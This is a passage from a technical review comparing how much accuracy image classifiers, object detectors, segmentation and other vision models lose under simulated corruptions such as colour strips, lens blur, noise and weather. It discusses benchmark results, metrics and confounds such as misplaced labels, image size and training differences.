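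| | Mask R-CNN, masks | 0.53 | 0.25 | 53% |
| | RTMDet | 0.60 | 0.54 | 10% |
| Face recognition, accepted true matches | FaceNet | 0.45 | 0.35 | 22% |
| | ArcFace | 0.84 | 0.77 | 9% |
| | AdaFace | 0.87 | 0.81 | 6% |
| Depth estimation, SSIM | BTS | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1% |
| | MiDaS | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1% |
| | Depth Anything | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0% |

The drops are the paper's own figures, and a few differ by a point from what the rounded scores give.

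On average, the classifiers lost 23 percent of their accuracy, the detectors 40 percent and the segmentation models 37 percent. Zhang and colleagues call task complexity the likely reason, but they ran no experiment to test that explanation, and their results only partly fit it.

YOLOv8 lost less than ResNet50 and ViT, and RTMDet lost less than all three classifiers. The classifier lost less in 13 of the 18 possible pairings of a classifier with a detector or segmentation model. Randomly shuffling the nine drops between the two groups would produce a pattern at least this favourable to classifiers 19 percent of the time. Nine results that vary this much are too few to establish a general gap.

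Task complexity also can't explain why RTMDet lost 10 percent and Mask R-CNN 53 percent, since both had to outline the same kinds of objects. That difference is more than twice the average gap between classification and detection. Training is a plausible cause, because the usual training for YOLOv8 and RTMDet randomly changes the colours of images, which should help the models handle strips of false colour. Müller and colleagues suggest that similar training may have helped YOLOX cope with the colour fringes in their blurred images. But nobody has tested this explanation by retraining Mask R-CNN with random colour changes and running it on images with the strips.

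SOLOv2 predicts masks directly, without first drawing boxes, so it should have lost clearly less accuracy than Mask R-CNN if box errors were the main reason for damaged masks. It lost 49 percent, compared with 53 percent for Mask R-CNN, which suggests that box errors were not the main reason. Mask R-CNN's masks lost only slightly more than its boxes, which gives little support to the idea that outlining objects adds a large extra weakness.

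Depth estimation lost almost no accuracy, even though the model has to produce a correct value for every pixel. This seems to contradict the complexity argument, but the score may hide much of the damage. Zhang and colleagues masked the predictions with the true depth maps, and they warn that this may underestimate the effect of an attack. The true maps in KITTI come from a laser scanner that measures only some of the pixels. If the rest are blank in both the true map and the masked prediction, they match perfectly however bad the original prediction was.

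The face recognition results show how much a model's quality can matter within one task. FaceNet, the weakest of the three models on clean images, lost 22 percent, about as much as a typical classifier, while AdaFace lost 6 percent.

### Objects that move out of their boxes

Part of the measured loss could come from annotated boxes that stayed in place while lost rows moved the objects upwards. Twenty strips require up to 40 lost rows. If a 100-pixel-tall object were below all 40, a perfect detection would have an IoU of only (100 − 40)/(100 + 40), or 0.43, with the annotated box.

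Most objects would move less than this. With ten strips, an object halfway down the picture moves by about ten pixels, and a 100-pixel object still has an IoU of 0.82. The table shows estimates of how often the shift alone would make a perfect detector fail at the 0.5 threshold. The estimates assume that every number of strips from 1 to 20 is equally common and that objects are spread evenly from top to bottom, and they ignore rows lost inside the object.

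| Height of the object, in pixels | Share of objects with an IoU below 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 16 | 62% |
| 32 | 40% |
| 60 | 17% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 120 or more | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe correcting the boxes only for their training experiment, not for the five-task comparison, so the drops in detection and segmentation may be partly an artefact of uncorrected boxes.

RTMDet's result limits how much of the accuracy loss misplaced labels can explain. If all three segmentation models were tested on the same images and labels, misplaced labels lowered all three scores. RTMDet lost 10 percent in total, from misplaced labels and real damage together, so the labels can explain only about 10 of the 53 percent that Mask R-CNN lost. This limit is approximate, because a misplaced label lowers a model's score only if the model would otherwise have found the object. But RTMDet scored higher on clean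 images, so it probably had at least as many objects to lose.

The same limit should roughly hold for boxes, since a shifted mask usually overlaps its old position no better than a shifted box does. For example, a disc that moves by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.41 with its old position, and a square that moves as far has an IoU of 0.5.

There is some reason to think that the labels were right. By Singh and Davis's figures, the median COCO object is about 60 pixels across in a 640 by 480 image. According to the table, a perfect detector scored against uncorrected labels would lose 17 percent of objects that size and a larger share of smaller ones. RTMDet's loss of only 10 percent is hard to reconcile with that, although real models find fewer small objects in the first place. DETR's result also suggests that the labels were right. In the training experiment, which used corrected boxes,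 it lost 50 percent of its mAP50 before any special training, almost the same as the 51 percent here.

The artefact is therefore unlikely to account for most of the large drops. An experiment could settle this by giving an image false colours without removing rows, then removing rows without changing the colours. Kang, Zhang and colleagues separated lost pixels from colour strips this way in *Anti-ESIA* (2024), but only for image classification, where a shift leaves the correct label unchanged.

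### Lens blur on classifiers and detectors

Müller and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem and includes more models. It is based on the fact that every lens has flaws, called aberrations, that spread a point of light into a small smear. Astigmatism stretches the smear in one direction, coma gives it a tail like a comet's, and trefoil pulls it into three lobes.

To calculate the smear, they describe how far the light wave deviates from its ideal shape across the opening of the lens:

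W = λ (A₁Z₁ + A₂Z₂ + …)

Here λ is the wavelength, each Z is a standard shape known as a Zernike polynomial, and each A sets the strength of one aberration. A Fourier transform turns W into the smear, and the software spreads every pixel in that pattern. It repeats the calculation for red, green and blue, so edges can have coloured fringes, as they do with a real lens.

Müller and colleagues built two tests from this. The first, OpticsBench, covers four types of aberration at five severities and applies one main type at a time. They had introduced it in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023), which tested only classifiers. There they matched the size of each smear to the disk-shaped blur of an older benchmark by comparing how much fine contrast remained. The blur is deliberately strong, and they expect real lenses to blur a whole image less.

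The second test, LensCorruptions, uses the designs of 100 real photographic lenses, picked from 718 to cover the full range of sharpness. It simulates the blur by tracing light through each design to five distances from the centre of the image. The simulation omits sensor noise and a camera's image processing, but its blur has the shapes and sizes that real lens designs produce.

The OpticsBench tests used the full validation sets of ImageNet and COCO. The tests with real lens designs used 5,000 ImageNet pictures from 100 classes and 1,000 COCO pictures. The detection score is mAP50:95. The table gives average scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

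| Blur | Classifiers, clean to blurred | Relative drop | Detectors, clean to blurred | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpticsBench | 76.6 to 42.7 | 44% | 46.8 to 25.7 | 45% |
| Real lens designs, all positions | 81.0 to 67.8 | 16% | 47.0 to 38.6 | 18% |
| Real lens designs, image centre | 81.0 to 70.8 | 13% | 46.9 to 40.9 | 13% |
| Real lens designs, near the edge | 81.0 to 63.4 | 22% | 46.9 to 35.7 | 24% |

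The first row averages 13 classifiers and eight detectors. The detectors lost slightly more than the classifiers in most rows, but never by more than about two points. This small gap is surprising because the detectors were scored with mAP50:95, which includes strict thresholds at which small errors in a box count heavily. Zhang and colleagues used the more lenient mAP50.

The choice of classifiers is enough to reverse a gap this small. Across all 72 classifiers that Müller and colleagues tested on OpticsBench, average accuracy fell from 73.0 to 36.8, a 50 percent drop and more than the detectors lost. That larger group includes old and small networks such as AlexNet.

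The loss of accuracy also depended heavily on training. A ResNet50 classifier with basic training lost 56 percent of its accuracy, the same as Faster R-CNN with a ResNet50 backbone. A ResNet50 trained longer on more varied images lost 47 percent. When Müller and colleagues added lens blur to the training images, the classifier's loss fell from 56 to 44 percent, and Faster R-CNN's fell further, from 56 to 39 percent.

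The difficulty of the labels also changed the result. Under OpticsBench blur, five classifiers lost an average of 35 percent of their accuracy on a set of 102 flower species, while the same five designs lost 60 percent on a set of 196 car models. Müller and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in training, but they also expect the car set to be harder because it has more classes and more variation within each class. Since the loss differed by 25 points between two classification datasets, a comparison between ImageNet and COCO can't isolate the effect of the task.

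Differences in image size also make the tasks harder to compare. Müller and colleagues reduced ImageNet pictures to 224 by 224 pixels before blurring them, but left COCO pictures at their original size. A smear ten pixels wide therefore covers a larger part of an ImageNet picture than of a COCO picture, but it is larger relative to the objects in COCO. Based on Singh and Davis's figures, the median object would be roughly 160 pixels across in the ImageNet pictures and 60 in the COCO ones, making the smear nearly three times as large relative to the COCO object. The same blur in pixels is therefore not equally difficult for both tasks, and it isn't obvious which measure would make the comparison fair.

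The blur was centred because an off-centre blur shifts the whole image slightly. The original version of coma was off-centre by up to 1.7 pixels, and centring it consistently raised detection scores at the highest severity. A shift of less than two pixels was enough to bias the results, so the possible 40-pixel shift in the colour strip experiment is harder to dismiss for small objects.

The type of corruption may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Random strips leave a classifier about half of the picture in its true colours, but they may cover a small object entirely. Lens blur damages the whole picture. If so, the gap between the tasks should be larger for patchy corruption than for uniform corruption, but neither group tested both kinds on the same models. Müller and colleagues also scored only boxes, so their near-tie is not evidence about masks.

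## Comparisons in which the tasks share a backbone

A classifier may lose less accuracy than a detector because its backbone is more robust. This explanation is plausible because much of a detector's robustness comes from its backbone, but comparing models that share a backbone rules it out. *Robust Onion* (2026) compared three detectors that find objects from text descriptions and found that, with the same Swin-L backbone, all three were about equally robust to image noise. Michaelis and colleagues also concluded that a better head can't recover information that the backbone has lost.

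When detection and classification use the same backbone, detection loses more accuracy than classification in only some studies. On everyday photographs, detection lost a larger share of its accuracy than classification with transformer backbones, and about the same share with ResNet-50. On satellite and aerial images, detection lost a much smaller share than classification with several backbones.

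### What a shared backbone leaves open

Some driving models run a single backbone and pass its features to several heads. More often, an experimenter starts from the same pretrained weights and trains a separate copy for each task. That further training can change how robust the backbone is.

*Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) tested whether a classifier's resistance to corruption carries over to other tasks. Yamada and Otani took ResNet-50 classifiers, including two trained to resist corruption, and attached a Mask R-CNN head for detection or an UperNet head for semantic segmentation. The corruption-resistant versions kept much of their advantage when the backbone was frozen and only the head was trained. When all the weights were trained, an ordinary Swin Transformer of similar size lost less accuracy under corruption than either version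 on both tasks, even though one of those versions had been the most robust of all the models on corrupted ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the corruption-resistant classifiers did no better than an ordinary ResNet-50 after all the weights were trained.

Because the backbones are frozen, detection and semantic segmentation can also be compared with identical backbone weights. With the ordinary ResNet-50, detection lost 36 percent of its accuracy under simulated noise, and segmentation lost 49 percent. Blur reduced detection accuracy more, by 44 percent compared with 29 percent for segmentation. Averaged over noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions, the loss was about 30 percent for both tasks.

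The training method can matter as much as any difference between tasks. *MoPET* (2026) adapted the same backbone, DINOv3, to the same medical image classification task in several ways. Under simulated corruption, the model lost 4.5 percentage points when the whole network had been trained, and 29.9 points when it had been adapted with AdaptFormer, which trains only small added modules.

Even when the backbones have identical weights, the tasks can differ in their images, image sizes, classes and scores. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, tested the same families of backbones on three tasks, but used images of 224 by 224 pixels for classification, 800 by 1,216 for detection and 512 by 512 for semantic segmentation. The difference in size creates the same difficulty with blur as in Müller and colleagues' comparison.

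### One driving model with two outputs

Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, removed most of these differences by testing two outputs from each of three models, HybridNets, A-YOLOM and YOLOP. Each model uses one backbone both to put boxes around vehicles and to mark the drivable area, the part of the road where the car can safely travel. According to *AurigaNet* (2026), HybridNets and YOLOP also detect lanes, but Liao and colleagues did not score that output.

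The study used 10,000 street images from the driving dataset BDD100K, sorted them by weather, scene and time of day, and split each category at random into four equal groups. One group stayed clean, and the others received 1 to 6, 7 to 12 or 13 to 20 simulated colour strips. The table gives the results for daytime images, with mAP50 for vehicles and mean IoU for the drivable area.

| Model | Output | Clean | 1–6 strips | 7–12 strips | 13–20 strips | Relative drop at 13–20 strips |
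|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridNets | vehicles | 0.796 | 0.686 | 0.473 | 0.283 | 64% |
| | drivable area | 0.906 | 0.884 | 0.836 | 0.790 | 13% |
| A-YOLOM | vehicles | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.513 | 0.327 | 61% |
| | drivable area | 0.907 | 0.884 | 0.834 | 0.782 | 14% |
| YOLOP | vehicles | 0.783 | 0.680 | 0.465 | 0.289 | 63% |
| | drivable area | 0.917 | 0.896 | 0.852 | 0.801 | 13% |

The other driving conditions gave similar results. With 13 to 20 strips, vehicle detection lost 56 to 71 percent of its accuracy, depending on the condition, and drivable-area segmentation lost 11 to 14 percent, both averaged over the three models. Each column uses different images, so the comparison is not paired. But each daytime group has about 1,300 images, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.28 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

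Misplaced labels can't explain it either, although they were a concern in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of five tasks. Liao and colleagues reproduced the false colours without deleting any rows. Their software overwrites the values inside each strip with values from the row below, which moves the strip's contents up by at most one pixel and leaves everything outside the strip in place. A shift of that size barely lowered mAP50 in Borji's test.

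To check the simulation, Liao and colleagues ran 12 detectors on photographs with real strips and on the same photographs with simulated strips in the same places. They found no significant difference in the accuracy lost, with p-values from 0.37 to 0.95. They did not run this check for drivable-area segmentation, so it is less certain that real strips would harm that output as little as the simulated ones did.

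Marking the drivable area held up far better under corruption than drawing boxes, even though it requires a decision about every pixel. This is evidence that a more detailed output is not always more fragile. The road is large, so errors along its edge remove only a small share of its area. It also lies in much the same part of most pictures taken from a car, so a model can partly guess where it is. A vehicle, however, may be small and almost anywhere along the road, and the model has to separate it from its neighbours.

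Part of the difference comes from how the tasks are scored. Mean IoU averages the IoU of each class, and here the classes are presumably the drivable area and everything else. If the drivable area fills a fifth of the picture and the model's only mistake is to miss 15 percent of it, the IoU is 0.85 for the drivable area and 0.96 for the rest. The mean is 0.91, close to the clean scores in the table. If the model misses 34 percent instead, the IoUs are 0.66 and 0.92, and the mean is 0.79, close to the scores with the most strips. Between these two cases, the IoU of the drivable area falls by 22 percent, while the mean falls by only 13 percent.

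A loss of 22 percent would still be far below the loss for vehicles. But mAP50 also penalises false detections and badly ordered confidence scores, and it gives a distant car the same weight as a near one. Computing mean IoU for the vehicles too, from a mask of all vehicle pixels, would show how much of the difference is due to the choice of metric. Lower confidence alone probably removed few vehicles, because Liao and colleagues kept every prediction with confidence above 0.001.

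Vehicle detection lost the most accuracy on highways, where the most severe corruption reduced it by 71 percent, compared with 59 percent on city streets. Liao and colleagues suggest that cluttered streets force a model to use finer details, which makes it more robust. Highway vehicles may also be farther away and therefore smaller in the image, but the paper does not report results by size.

This experiment had no image classifier, so it can't show whether detection is more fragile than classification. It tested semantic segmentation, so the result is weak evidence about instance segmentation. The drop in mean IoU was small, but even a small drop can include dangerous mistakes, such as marking an oncoming lane as drivable.

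### Satellite and aerial images

*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) did include classification. It tested backbones pretrained on satellite and aerial images, using 12 simulated corruptions at five severities each. The classifiers identified the type of scene, such as an airport or a farm, the detectors found objects of 20 classes, and the semantic segmentation models labelled land cover in a city. Eight backbones appear in all three tests. The table gives relative drops, averaged over the corruptions.

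| Backbone | Pretraining | Classification | Detection | Semantic segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatMAE | filling in hidden patches | 17% | 9% | 17% |
| ScaleMAE | filling in hidden patches | 34% | 10% | 13% |
| RVSA | filling in hidden patches | 35% | 12% | 15% |
| SatMAE++ | filling in hidden patches | 26% | 9% | 14% |
| RemoteCLIP, ViT-B | matching pictures to text | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| RemoteCLIP, ViT-L | matching pictures to text | 5% | 9% | 11% |
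| GeoRSCLIP, ViT-B | matching pictures to text | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| GeoRSCLIP, ViT-L | matching pictures to text | 6% | 9% | 14% |

With RVSA, classification accuracy fell from 84.60 to 55.26 percent, while detection mAP fell from 70.96 to 62.51. With the larger RemoteCLIP backbone, classification instead lost the least. Detection lost between 9 and 12 percent of its original mAP in all cases, so whether it looks fragile next to classification in this benchmark depends almost entirely on how much accuracy the classifier lost.

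Li and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. A network that learns to fill in hidden patches has to reproduce local detail, which noise and blur destroy. A network that learns to match pictures to text relies more on the meaning of the whole scene. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why detectors whose backbones learned to fill in patches stayed so accurate. If pretraining had made the features sensitive to corruption, detection should have lost accuracy too.

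The training that followed may explain the difference. For detection, Li and colleagues attached a large head called Oriented R-CNN and fine-tuned the model for 12 epochs at an initial learning rate of 0.00001. For classification, they added a single linear layer and trained for 100 epochs, starting at 0.001. They do not state whether they froze the backbone for classification, but they may well have, because the higher rate suits a new layer on frozen features better than a whole pretrained transformer. If so, only one layer could adapt the features learned for filling in patches to classification, whereas detection training could change the features themselves. The results of *MoPET* suggest that such a choice can produce differences this large.

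The classifiers were also at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues set blur strength in pixels, and the classification images were 256 pixels across, compared with 800 for detection. The strongest motion blur therefore spanned 4 percent of the image's width for classification and little more than 1 percent for detection. Averaged over severities, motion blur reduced RVSA's classification accuracy by 72 percent and its detection accuracy by 11 percent. With RemoteCLIP's larger backbone, the classifier was otherwise very robust, but it still lost 22 percent of its accuracy, compared with 11 percent for the detector.

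Blur size doesn't fully explain the difference. RVSA also lost 62 percent on classification and 11 percent on detection under Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel's brightness by an amount that doesn't depend on the picture's width.

Three of the 12 changes rotate, rescale or shift the picture, which moves its contents without damaging them. Li and colleagues adjusted the annotated boxes to match. Without these three changes, RVSA's classification loss rises to 43 percent and its detection loss stays at 12 percent. For RemoteCLIP's larger backbone, the losses become 6 percent for classification and 8 percent for detection.

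The benchmark also contains a comparison in which the tasks share all their weights. Some of its models combine a vision backbone with a language model, so one network can answer a question about a picture or return a box around an object that the user describes. Both tests use VRSBench, a set of annotated aerial images, with the nine corruptions that don't move the image's contents. An answer counts as correct if a grading model marks it as matching the reference, and a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

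| Model | Questions, clean to corrupted | Relative drop | Boxes, clean to corrupted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoChat | 56.6 to 55.1 | 2.8% | 19.0 to 16.7 | 11.8% |
| GeoChat, trained on VRSBench | 75.8 to 74.7 | 1.5% | 55.5 to 52.4 | 5.7% |
| VHM | 61.7 to 60.9 | 1.3% | 37.2 to 34.7 | 6.6% |
| Falcon | 33.3 to 32.7 | 1.6% | 73.3 to 67.7 | 7.6% |

The relative drop in accuracy was about four to five times as large for boxes as for answers. This is some of the best evidence that locating an object is more fragile than recognising what a picture contains, because neither the backbone nor its training can explain the difference.

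But a model can answer some questions without looking closely at the picture. Another model, LHRS-Bot, scored the same 35.72 percent on clean images and under seven of the nine corruptions, so its answers can hardly have depended on fine detail. Naming the type of scene is a fairer counterpart to classification. Under the same nine corruptions, GeoChat lost 6 percent of its accuracy on scenes and 12 percent on boxes, while VHM lost 5 percent on scenes and 7 percent on boxes. The gap is smaller here, and the scene pictures come from a different dataset. In percentage points, both models lost more on scenes (about 4 points) than on boxes (about 2).

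### Corrupted ImageNet and corrupted COCO

The longest-standing comparison uses ImageNet-C and COCO-C, which apply largely the same simulated corruptions to ImageNet and COCO. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reported that a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet to 39.2 percent on ImageNet-C, a relative drop of 48 percent. According to Michaelis and colleagues, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone lost 50 percent of its mAP50:95 on COCO-C. Having to predict boxes therefore seems to have added almost nothing to the loss, even though mAP50:95 includes strict overlap thresholds.

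*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tests both tasks with a wider range of backbones. It introduces a family of transformers called fully attentional networks (FANs). A FAN uses the usual attention between positions in the image, and also uses attention to reweight the channels, the separate features computed at each position. The "Hybrid" versions have convolutional layers in their early stages.

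| Backbone | Classification, clean to corrupted | Relative drop | Detection, clean to corrupted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 to 38.8 | 49% | 39.9 to 21.3 | 47% |
| Swin-T | 81.3 to 55.4 | 32% | 46.0 to 29.3 | 36% |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 to 58.1 | 27% | 40.0 to 26.9 | 33% |
| FAN-T-Hybrid | 80.1 to 57.4 | 28% | 45.8 to 29.7 | 35% |
| FAN-S-Hybrid | 83.5 to 64.7 | 23% | 49.1 to 35.5 | 28% |
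| FAN-L-Hybrid | 84.3 to 68.3 | 19% | 54.1 to 40.6 | 25% |
| FAN-L-Hybrid, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 86.5 to 73.6 | 15% | 55.1 to 42.0 | 24% |

Detection lost a larger share of its accuracy than classification with all six transformer backbones, by 4 to 9 percentage points. The largest FAN used a different detection head, Cascade Mask R-CNN, but this probably made little difference, since FAN-S-Hybrid lost almost the same share with either head. Both tasks lost less with better backbones. Replacing ResNet-50 with FAN-L-Hybrid cut the loss in detection by 22 points, several times the gap between the two tasks.

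The gap may appear only with the newer backbones partly because of how they were trained to classify. Zhou and colleagues trained them on heavily altered pictures, for example by blending two images, distorting colours or erasing patches. When they retrained ResNet-50 as a classifier with such methods, its relative drop in accuracy shrank from 49 percent to 36 percent in their main results, although another table in the paper implies a drop of 44 percent after what appears to be the same change. Both figures are below the 47 percent that detection lost with ResNet-50, so modernising only the classifier's training is enough to create a gap.

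For detection, Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned each transformer on clean COCO images. Yamada and Otani's results suggest that this can reduce the robustness acquired on ImageNet. In one of their experiments, a lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduced the relative drop in detection, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images. The gap with the FANs may therefore come partly from fine-tuning. Freezing the backbone and training both a classification head and a detection head on it would test this, but Zhou and colleagues did not do so.

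The gap also depends strongly on the type of corruption. The next table breaks down the losses for FAN-L-Hybrid.

| Simulated corruption | Classification | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 17% | 31% |
| Impulse noise | 16% | 30% |
| Motion blur | 23% | 39% |
| Defocus | 30% | 39% |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 28% |
| Snow | 22% | 24% |
| Lower contrast | 14% | 15% |
| Changed brightness | 6% | 5% |
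| Fog | 15% | 7% |

Detection lost far more than classification under noise, blur and compression, which destroy fine detail. It lost about as much as classification when the contrast or brightness changed, and only half as much in simulated fog. DeiT-S shows the same pattern. Under Gaussian noise, classification lost 28 percent and detection lost 45 percent, while in fog they lost 24 and 14 percent respectively. Whether an overall average shows a gap therefore depends on which corruptions it includes.

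Zhou and colleagues downloaded ImageNet-C ready-made but generated the COCO-C images themselves, so the strength of corruption at a given severity may differ slightly between the two benchmarks. ImageNet-C includes pixelation, while their version of COCO-C has spatter instead. On the 15 shared corruptions, FAN-L-Hybrid lost 19 percent on classification and 25 percent on detection, the same result as before.

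The pattern could arise because detectors need fine detail to place their boxes or, more simply, because objects are much smaller in COCO than in ImageNet. Noise and blur can erase a small object that fog would leave faint but recognisable, whether the task is detection or classification. The FAN results don't distinguish between these explanations, because every backbone was tested on ImageNet for classification and on COCO for detection.

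## How much detectors and segmenters lose across model families

In tests, detectors and instance segmentation models kept from about 30 to just over 80 percent of their clean accuracy under simulated corruption. Much of that range comes from differences in the backbone, the training, the test images and the choice of corruptions. The design of the head seems to matter less, which makes it harder to attribute the loss to predicting boxes and masks.

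### The first benchmark

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues applied 15 simulated corruptions, each at five severities, to the test images of PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. They called the corrupted sets PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital changes such as JPEG compression. Developers are not supposed to train on any of the 15, but they can use four other corruptions for tuning.

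Their term for retention is relative performance under corruption (rPC), which is the mean performance under corruption (mPC) divided by the clean score:

mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P_{c,s}

rPC = mPC / P_clean

Here P_{c,s} is the score under corruption c at severity s, and N_c and N_s are the numbers of corruptions and severities.

Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone kept 60 percent of its accuracy on corrupted images from PASCAL VOC, 50 percent on COCO and 33 percent on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues point to the simple images in PASCAL VOC and the many small objects in Cityscapes as reasons for the spread. The clean scores on COCO and Cityscapes were almost equal, at 36.3 and 36.4, so lower clean accuracy can't explain the difference between those two. PASCAL VOC is harder to compare because its score is mAP50, while the others use mAP50:95.

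Training made a large difference too. Michaelis and colleagues added a second copy of every training picture, repainted with the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so that the detector had to rely more on shape. Retention on Cityscapes rose from 33 to 47 percent, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. When they trained on the repainted COCO pictures alone, retention rose from 50 to 66 percent, but the score on corrupted images fell from 18.2 to 14.1. Retention rose only because the clean score fell proportionally more.

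### Stronger backbones, more elaborate heads

Faster R-CNN retained 50 percent of its accuracy on COCO-C with ResNet-50, 54 percent with the deeper ResNet-101 and 57 percent with the largest version of ResNeXt-101, a related but more powerful network. But all three lost nearly the same number of points (18.1, 17.6 and 17.9). If corruption always lowers the score by L points, retention is 1 − L/P_clean, which rises with the clean score, P_clean. With L at 18, a detector that starts at 36.3 keeps 50 percent and one that starts at 41.3 keeps 56 percent. Michaelis and colleagues found this fixed loss under every kind of corruption except blur.

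More elaborate heads lost part of their advantage on corrupted images. Cascade R-CNN, which refines each box over several stages, was 4.1 points better than Faster R-CNN on clean images but only 1.9 points better on corrupted ones. Three of the tested models achieve nearly the same clean score in different ways, which makes them useful to compare.

| Detector | Change from the baseline | Clean | Corrupted | Retention |
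|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | none | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | head | 40.4 | 20.1 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN, smaller ResNeXt-101 | backbone | 40.1 | 22.3 | 56% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 with deformable convolutions | backbone | 40.0 | 22.4 | 56% |

Deformable convolutions let a network adjust the points it samples to fit an object's shape. The one-stage RetinaNet also retained 50 percent, as did Mask R-CNN and its cascaded version in their box predictions.

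Replacing the box-drawing step hardly changed retention, which suggests that most of the damage happens before the head. If corruption causes the backbone to miss half of the objects, a head that draws better boxes will still draw them only around the other half, so its score also falls by about half.

This is evidence against any particular head being the cause of the loss, but locating objects could still contribute to it. Every head in the comparison had to produce boxes and meet the same overlap thresholds, so a loss shared by all of them would not show up as a difference between them.

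### Newer detectors

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers far more models. Its detection half tests 61 detectors, mostly on COCO, under 25 simulated corruptions. These are the 15 from COCO-C, eight from a newer set that takes account of depth in the scene, and two forms of video compression. The main score is not an average but the detector's lowest mAP under any corruption at severity 3, leaving out video compression:

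GAM₃ = min_c mAP_{c,3}

The generalisation ability measure (GAM) was very low for every detector because nearly all of them failed under the depth-aware versions of fog and motion blur. Under most corruptions, however, scores were reasonable, though well below those on clean images. The benchmark's main findings were the same when averages were used instead of GAM.

Detectors with transformer backbones did clearly better under corruption than those with convolutional backbones, although the two groups were close on clean images. The exception was ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network that did about as well as the transformers, so convolution itself is probably not the weakness. Most of the convolutional backbones were ResNets and ResNeXts, which are older designs.

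Robustness again varied less with the detection head than with the backbone. The benchmark includes three descendants of DETR (DINO, DDQ-DETR and Co-DETR), each with ResNet-50 and with Swin-L, a large transformer. With ResNet-50, they had decent accuracy on clean images but very poor accuracy on corrupted ones. With Swin-L, they were among the better models on both. As a group, detectors that predict a set of objects by attention had the highest clean accuracy, but only those with a large Swin backbone were also more robust than other designs.

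Model size correlated moderately with robustness, less strongly than earlier work on classifiers would suggest. However, replacing ResNet-50 with the much larger Swin-L changes both size and architecture. The benchmark also used ready-made models with different training histories, so its results can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training.

Two 2026 papers from one German group extend the comparison to more recent real-time detectors. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR on COCO. They assigned each image one type of corruption and raised its severity from 1 to 5. Accuracy fell steadily for all four models, along similar curves. RT-DETR, a transformer detector, was not obviously more or less robust than YOLOv9 and YOLO11, which are conventional one-stage models.

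In their taxonomy of image degradation, Becker and colleagues tested the same four detectors on 59 kinds of distortion: 19 in the style of COCO-C, 24 from research on how people perceive image quality, and 16 that imitate faults in cameras and their electronics. At the same nominal severity, the COCO-C-style distortions usually harmed detection more than the perceptual ones. They attribute this to the COCO-C style being designed to stress-test models, while the perceptual distortions are meant to represent levels of visible quality.

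Their own measurements also suggest a more mundane reason. Four of the 24 perceptual distortions, including "colour shift" and "quantization", left the images unchanged at all five levels by every measure they used. The severity scales for the camera faults are also uneven. A simulated broken sensor scored about 19 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio at every level, while a simulated fault in the transfer cable went from a faint 32.9 decibels at level 1 to 12.9 at level 5. An average over the five levels therefore covers a wide range of severity for the cable fault but almost none for the sensor. Some of the camera faults also made accuracy collapse abruptly, which the usual benchmark corruptions rarely do.

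### Instance segmentation

In Michaelis and colleagues' tests, retention was about one point lower for masks than for boxes. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Instance Segmentation Models*, Altındiş, Dalva and colleagues (2021) took models trained on clean COCO images and measured their mask AP under 15 simulated corruptions, all at severity 3.

With a ResNet-50 backbone, most versions of Mask R-CNN retained 56 or 57 percent of their accuracy, whether they had a plain head, a cascaded head or PointRend, a head that redraws masks at finer resolution. Changing the backbone had more effect. Retention reached 71 percent with Swin-S and MViTv2-T, both transformers, and 70 percent with SpineNet-96, a convolutional network whose layers move back and forth between resolutions instead of steadily shrinking the image. SpineNet-96 was trained for 350 epochs, compared with 36 for the transformers, so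 its layout may not explain all of its improvement.

Altındiş and colleagues conclude that one-stage models are more robust than multi-stage ones, but their evidence comes mainly from the YOLACT family. YOLACT and YOLACT++, which build each mask by blending a small set of shared templates, retained 67 and 73 percent of their clean-image scores. SOLO and SOLOv2, which are also one-stage models, retained 58 and 59 percent, barely more than Mask R-CNN. The YOLACT models came from a different codebase with a different training schedule, which could account for some of their advantage. YOLACT++ also had a higher absolute score on corrupted images, beating Mask R-CNN by 3.8 points despite scoring 3.4 points less on clean ones.

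In the experiment, switching from batch normalisation to group normalisation raised accuracy under low contrast from 24.1 to 34.4, and average retention from 56 to 63 percent. Both methods rescale a network's features at many points by subtracting a mean μ and dividing by a standard deviation σ. Batch normalisation, the usual method, applies values of μ and σ stored during training, while group normalisation calculates them from each image. At severity 3, the contrast corruption shrinks every pixel's distance from the mean to a fifth. The first features shrink with it, and so does a σ calculated from that image, so their ratio stays about the same. A stored σ does not change, so the features remain smaller after batch normalisation. However, batch normalisation did better when the models were applied to clean images from other datasets.

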